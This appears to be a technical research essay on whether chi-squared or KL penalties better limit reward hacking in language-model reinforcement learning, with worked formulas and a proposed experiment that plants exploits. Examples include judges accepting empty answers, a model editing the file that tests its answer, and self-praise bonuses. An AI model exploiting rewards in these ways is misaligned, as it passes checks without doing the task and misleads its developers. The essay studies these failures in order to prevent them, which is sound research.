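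The opponent's best move against a given policy depends on the penalty. If training makes an output 1,000 times as likely, the KL opponent subtracts β·log(1,000), or 6.9β, from its reward. The chi-squared opponent subtracts 999β minus a constant that is the same for every output. The chi-squared penalty therefore assumes much larger errors on outputs whose probability rises sharply than the KL penalty does.

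For any given error, let A be the most that any policy could gain from it, compared with the base policy, after paying the penalty. Then every policy satisfies

E[V] − E₀[V] ≥ (E[U] − E₀[U]) − β·D − A

The table gives A at β = 1 for several errors.

| Error in the proxy reward | A under KL | A under chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 20 points too high on 1 output in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 0.0002 |
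| 20 points too high on 1 output in 1,000 | 13.1 | 0.20 |
| 20 points too high on 1 output in 10 | 15.7 | 13.5 |

The two penalties differ little for normal errors and common exploits, but greatly for rare exploits. As β goes to zero, A approaches the largest error under both, so neither penalty offers any protection in the limit. The adversarial model alone cannot determine which penalty is better, because each is the right response to its own adversary, so a designer still has to know which kind of error the reward model makes.

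The assumptions of Huang and colleagues (a small average squared error under the base policy) and Laidlaw and colleagues (a correlated proxy) say less about the form of the errors, and both favor chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the stricter assumption that the error never exceeds some constant, because they found that proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in realistic cases. (If it did hold with a small constant, no penalty would be necessary.)

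A designer can partly check the squared-error assumption if the errors have a known range, for example because the designer clips the scores and true reward is bounded. Suppose no error exceeds 20 and people label 16,000 base answers without finding a large one. Then the rate of large errors is below 3/16,000, with 95% confidence. At β = 1, these errors can add at most about 0.04 to A under chi-squared, but up to 11.4 under KL. The sample therefore nearly rules out serious harm under chi-squared but is almost useless under KL. This is an advantage of chi-squared, although 16,000 labels are expensive and the range of true reward may be hard to know.

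### Would anyone notice the extreme rewards?

In an online discussion of Kwa and colleagues' main theorem, a commenter objected that a policy can learn to exploit very rare, enormous scores only if training samples them. Rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare should then be easy to spot as outliers. One co-author accepted the criticism and changed a claim that the behavior could be "impossible" to detect to "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods that optimize better and are harder for people to inspect.

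The commenter's argument is good for truly heavy tails. Suppose a policy scores above 10,000 once in 1,000 answers, enough to raise its average reward by about 10. A training batch of 512 answers has a 40% chance of containing such an answer, so logging the highest score in each batch would reveal it quickly. The commenter also raised an exception, a model that works out how the reward is calculated and goes straight to an exploit it has never tried.

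Outliers are a less reliable warning of exploits when reward scores have a narrow range. An exploit that scores 10 where good answers score 9 does not stand out, but training can still favor it. The programming failures that Gui and colleagues found are of this kind, since detecting them requires correctness labels. So although heavy-tailed errors are the worst case for KL in theory, they are among the easiest to notice in practice, at least while people can inspect the training data.

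### Pass/fail rewards

Much reasoning and agent training now uses pass/fail rewards. If true reward is also 0 or 1, the error cannot exceed 1 and the tail limit doesn't matter. The important quantities are how often the check accepts a wrong answer and how that rate varies between prompts. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so looking for extreme rewards won't detect it.

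When the proxy reward is bounded, V can still make the error heavy-tailed. An agent may pass its tests and also do serious damage that the tests ignore, and the size of that damage may have no practical limit.

A pass/fail reward does limit how much worse training can make this. If the base policy passes a prompt with probability q, the density ratio that all passing answers share cannot exceed 1/q, so training can make any kind of damage at most 1/q times as frequent on that prompt. If q is 10%, the limit is a factor of 10, whatever the penalty and however extreme the damage.

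On hard prompts this limit is too loose to help. If the base policy passes once in a million attempts, the reward allows a density ratio of up to a million. The choice of penalty then matters again, because chi-squared limits the ratio much more tightly than KL does.

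## Which experiment would settle the dispute?

Nobody knows how often real reward models make the rare, high-scoring errors that the penalties handle differently. An experimenter can control this by planting exploits of chosen frequency, score and harm in a reward model, then training against it under each penalty. Those runs would show whether chi-squared's theoretical advantage holds in actual training. Further runs with an unmodified reward model would show whether the advantage matters in practice.

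### Finding each penalty's peak

Each penalty needs its own sweep of β, because the same β doesn't mean the same strength under different divergences. The sweep should start with a penalty so strong that the policy hardly moves and end with one so weak that gold reward has clearly fallen. If gold reward never falls, the highest gold reward in the sweep may not be the peak.

Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers are good, with proxy and true reward 1, and 0.1% are exploits, with proxy reward 3 and true reward −1. The rest earn 0 on both. Under KL, true reward peaks at 0.25 when β is about 0.67, and is within 10% of that peak only for β between 0.56 and 0.90. A grid whose neighboring values differ by a factor of about three, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues used for their language model, would miss this range more than half the time. A second sweep around that grid's best value, in steps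 of a factor of about 1.25, would find it.

The experimenter should then rerun each penalty's best setting with new random seeds and report only the new runs, because picking the best of several noisy results overstates the peak. If nine strengths were equally good, the best of the nine results would exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average. The overstatement is larger for the penalty with noisier runs, which was KL in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment.

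Given how much the runs in that experiment varied, it would take about 36 seeds per penalty to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap as small as the one between its peaks. Laidlaw and colleagues used five, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which studies loopholes in a coding environment, reports four or five runs per condition.

Finding no difference between the peaks would not show that they are equal, since a small experiment can miss a real gap. The experimenter should decide in advance how small a gap would be negligible, then test whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. This method is called the two one-sided tests procedure, and Donald Schuirmann analyzed it in 1987 for comparing drug formulations.

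### What to plot

The simplest way to test whether changing the divergence only relabels the penalty strength β is to plot gold reward against proxy reward, with β on neither axis. If two penalties produce the same policies at different strengths, their curves will coincide.

Plots against a divergence are harder to interpret. By definition, the KL-penalized policy has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL distance, so KL always looks most efficient when plotted against KL, and the same holds for chi-squared. The choice of axis also changes how large a gap in true reward appears. In the example above, the KL policy's true reward peaks at 0.25. A chi-squared policy has a true reward of 0.42 if matched to that peak on KL distance, 0.45 if matched on proxy reward, and 0.67 if matched on chi-squared distance.

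*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives another reason to plot results against several axes. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same degree of optimization, but the two methods' results looked similar when plotted against proxy reward. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, which adds KL without any optimization.

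### Planting exploits

Three recent testbeds provide most of the method. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, controlled how often the base policy produces an exploit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a language model as the judge, and some judges accepted empty answers such as a lone "{". Before this training, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3% to 4% of them with each type of empty answer. The more common a type was in the fine-tuning data, the more often the model then produced it.

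*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of exploits from 5% to 20%. Exploitation started earlier with larger shares, and the amount of data could not explain the difference. In an experiment on penalties, the fine-tuned model must also serve as the base policy, because the planted frequency would not determine the exploit's density ratio if the penalty measured distance from the original model.

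In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add a bonus to a judge's score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The experimenter controls the exploit's score by setting the size of the bonus, and tracks the score without the bonus. The experiment needs an adjustable bonus because the other two testbeds use essentially pass/fail rewards, under which KL and chi-squared give the same policies on a single prompt.

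Training doesn't use the true reward, so the experimenter can test any value for the exploit's harm by rescoring the same trained models.

The table gives the peak true reward that the formulas predict for the example as the exploit's frequency and score vary. The good answer still has a frequency of 10% and a score of 1, and the exploit's true reward is still −1. Best-of-n is the ratio-cap control.

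| Exploit's frequency and proxy reward | KL | Chi-squared | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, scores 3 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000, scores 9 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 100, scores 3 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 10, scores 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100, scores 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 in 100, scores 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Squaring every score turns the top row into the one below it. The penalties can therefore differ even when an exploit is more common than one in a million. This matters because fine-tuning can plant an exploit at one in a hundred much more easily than at one in a million.

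The experiment would need 720 training runs to cover six rows, two penalties, twelve strengths and five seeds. Lyu and colleagues report an average of 4.8 GPU-hours for a main run, so the total would be about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 14 times what their whole project used.

### What each side predicts

| Condition | Proponents of chi-squared | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon exploit that outscores the good answer | Chi-squared peaks well above KL | Equal peaks |
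| Exploit as common as the good answer | Neither penalty beats the base policy | The same |
| Exploit scores no higher than the good answer | Equal peaks | The same |
| All scores multiplied by 10 | Peaks unchanged, best β ten times larger | The same |
| All scores squared | KL's peak falls proportionally more | Both peaks fall alike |
| Unmodified reward model, more labels | A clear gap that shrinks as labels increase | No meaningful gap, and labels raise both peaks |

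A moderate skeptic could accept the proponents' predictions for every planted exploit and dispute only the last row, because real reward models may rarely make such errors. The planted runs can't show how often they do.

The strongest skeptical claim is that changing the penalty is equivalent to changing β. A single well-replicated condition would refute this as a general claim if the curves of gold against proxy reward for different penalties differed by more than the variation between seeds.

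The claim of equal peaks fails if, after a fine sweep of both penalties, chi-squared's peak exceeds KL's by more than the margin chosen in advance. If the peaks match in the top three rows of the first table, the predictions from the proponents' formulas were wrong about training. Best-of-n helps locate the fault because it needs no training. If it reaches its predicted peak but the trained policies don't reach theirs, the planted exploits work as intended and the problem is in the training.

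Testing the tail limit requires an exploit whose errors depend on the answer itself, since random noise averages out. An experimenter could fine-tune the base model to include a stock phrase in 10% of its answers and, after each use, to repeat it 10% of the time. If each repetition multiplies the reward bonus for the phrase by 2.15, the bonus has roughly a Pareto tail with index 3, which a chi-squared budget can control but a KL budget can't. If each repetition multiplies it by 4.64, the index is 1.5, and only divergences of order above 3 work. Training can reach the extreme scores step by step, because a policy that has learned to use the phrase several times will still sometimes use it once more.

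With index 3 and at most five uses of the phrase, a policy can raise the average bonus by 10 at a KL divergence of about 2.0. With ten uses allowed, the same gain takes only about 0.08. In both cases it takes a chi-squared divergence of at least 70. The tail limit would therefore be irrelevant in practice if proxy reward under a fixed KL budget did not rise as the experimenter allowed more uses.

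### Why a penalty can look safer than it is

Training can only reinforce what the policy samples. Each run by Lyu and colleagues sampled 76,800 answers, so an exploit with a frequency of one in a million would have had about a 7% chance of appearing at all. Exploits took over only after the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 answers that used them. To reach those counts, an exploit with a frequency of one in 1,000 would need three to ten times as many samples as each run had, unless training raised its frequency early on.

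Without planting, the model used any of the 14 types of exploit in 19 of 174,760 answers, and none of the three control runs led to exploitation. Wang and colleagues saw no exploitation in two of their eight settings and suspect that the features were too rare. A KL penalty would have looked safe in all these runs. Every condition therefore needs a run with no penalty, and the condition is informative only if the exploit takes over in that run. The run with no penalty is also a realistic baseline, since some recent work drops the KL penalty for rule-checked tasks, as Ackermann and colleagues point out.

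A small experiment may also miss a rare exploit that a large commercial run could find. To check for this, the experimenter can start some runs from a policy that already exploits the reward, while still measuring distance from the original base policy. With either KL or chi-squared, the penalized objective has a single best policy, so these runs should stop exploiting if the penalty outweighs the reward gained from the exploit. If they keep exploiting while runs from the base policy never find the exploit, something other than the penalty prevented it in the runs from the base policy.

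The training algorithm can also change the effective penalty. GRPO usually rescales rewards within each group, so the effective β varies from prompt to prompt. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the effect on training that it had on easy ones. Ackermann and colleagues use a variant of GRPO without the rescaling. Multiplying all scores by 10 is a quick test for rescaling. If the best β does not rise about tenfold, the algorithm is rescaling the rewards.

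### Measuring the divergence

A chi-squared penalty on tokens differs from one on whole answers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a language model, the KL divergence between whole answers equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token. This equality does not hold for chi-squared divergence. If each of 100 tokens independently has a chi-squared divergence (without the ½) of 0.025 from the base model, the token-level total is 2.5, but the divergence between whole answers is 1.025¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 10.8.

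The experiment should apply whole-answer penalties through the reward. If w is a sampled answer's density ratio between the trained and reference policies, subtracting β·log w from the answer's score gives the correct gradient for KL, and subtracting β·w gives it for chi-squared. Adding the penalty directly to the loss can penalize a different divergence from the one intended, as may have happened in Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model runs.

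The log density ratio of a single answer, log w, is easy to compute because it is the sum of the differences in token log-probabilities. The average of w is much harder to estimate. Suppose log w is normally distributed across the trained policy's answers and the KL divergence is 10 nats. The standard deviation of log w must then be about 4.5, since 1/w has to average 1. A sample of a thousand answers is enough to estimate the KL divergence to within about 0.14 nats, but the average of w depends mostly on answers with log w near 30, which occur about once in 250,000. Higher-order Rényi divergences are even harder to estimate, and Zhang and colleagues estimated theirs on only 16 prompts.

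Planted exploits partly solve the problem of measuring divergence. If the experimenter sorts answers into good, exploit and other, the divergence between the category frequencies is a lower bound on the full divergence, because grouping answers can never increase a divergence. The experimenter can estimate this bound by counting the answers in each category. Best-of-n also has known upper bounds, which at n = 100 are 3.6 nats for the KL divergence and 3.9 nats for the Rényi divergence of order 2.

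An inaccurate estimate also undermines the hard-budget control, in which the trainer adjusts β to hold the divergence at a target. If the estimate misses the largest ratios, the policy will exceed its chi-squared budget unnoticed, whereas a KL budget is much easier to enforce.

The experiment needs a gold measure that the model cannot exploit. Khalifa and colleagues ask the model for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number and let it edit the file that tests the answer. Their true reward, which is not used in training, checks the expression against the original problem. Lyu and colleagues use a rule-based check of the final answer, which agreed with a blind human audit on 195 of 200 answers. Open-ended writing has no such check, so a learned gold model would need to be backed up by human judgments of the most heavily optimized answers.

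### An unmodified reward model

Planted exploits may be easier to guard against than natural ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares planted loopholes with realistic regulations. Discoveries levelled off early for the planted loopholes, but the realistic regulations kept yielding new exploits after earlier ones were closed. A penalty that suppresses one known exploit may therefore work less well against a reward model that has many.

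The runs with an unmodified reward model should vary its quality as well as the penalty, for example by repeating the sweeps with reward models trained on 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 comparisons. The most useful result would be the number of extra comparisons needed to raise the peak true reward under KL as much as switching to chi-squared does. The switch would be valuable if that number were in the tens of thousands, but a few hundred would favor the skeptics because the switch would then add very little.

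Two controls from earlier work would help. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) includes a model trained directly on the gold reward, which shows how much any better reward could achieve. *Shallow Beliefs* includes an environment with every loophole patched. If chi-squared still beats KL in that environment, its advantage must come from something other than preventing exploitation.

### Tuning without a gold reward

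Outside an experiment, a developer usually has no gold reward, so they cannot see where it peaks and have to guess β. A penalty that loses less gold reward when the guess is bad is worth having even if its peak is no higher.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model results, peak true reward is nearly equal under chi-squared and KL, but averaged over all nine regularization strengths they tested, median true reward is about 15.5 under chi-squared and 13.3 under KL. Both averages are below the base policy's 16.37, so a developer who picked one of those strengths at random would, on average, have done better to keep the base policy.

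Choosing a penalty that is probably too strong works better. A developer who aimed for a chi-squared β of 0.008, ten times the best value, would still have beaten the base policy even if the effective strength had been ten times higher or lower. With KL, the workable range is narrower, so the error would have to be less than a factor of two either way.

An experiment should therefore report how far β can fall below its best value before the policy does worse than the base. For the exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers and scores 3, β can fall by a factor of 1.4 under KL and 23 under chi-squared, according to the formulas. If retraining the reward model doubled the spread of its scores, the effective β would halve, and true reward would drop from 0.25 to −0.55 under KL and from 0.94 to 0.90 under chi-squared.

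The experiment can also test which penalty gives better results in ordinary use by having someone tune each one without access to gold reward. The tuner would see only what a developer normally has, which is the proxy scores, the measured divergence and a modest set of human labels on base-policy answers, and would choose β by a rule written down beforehand. The experimenters would then score the resulting policies on gold reward over many seeds.
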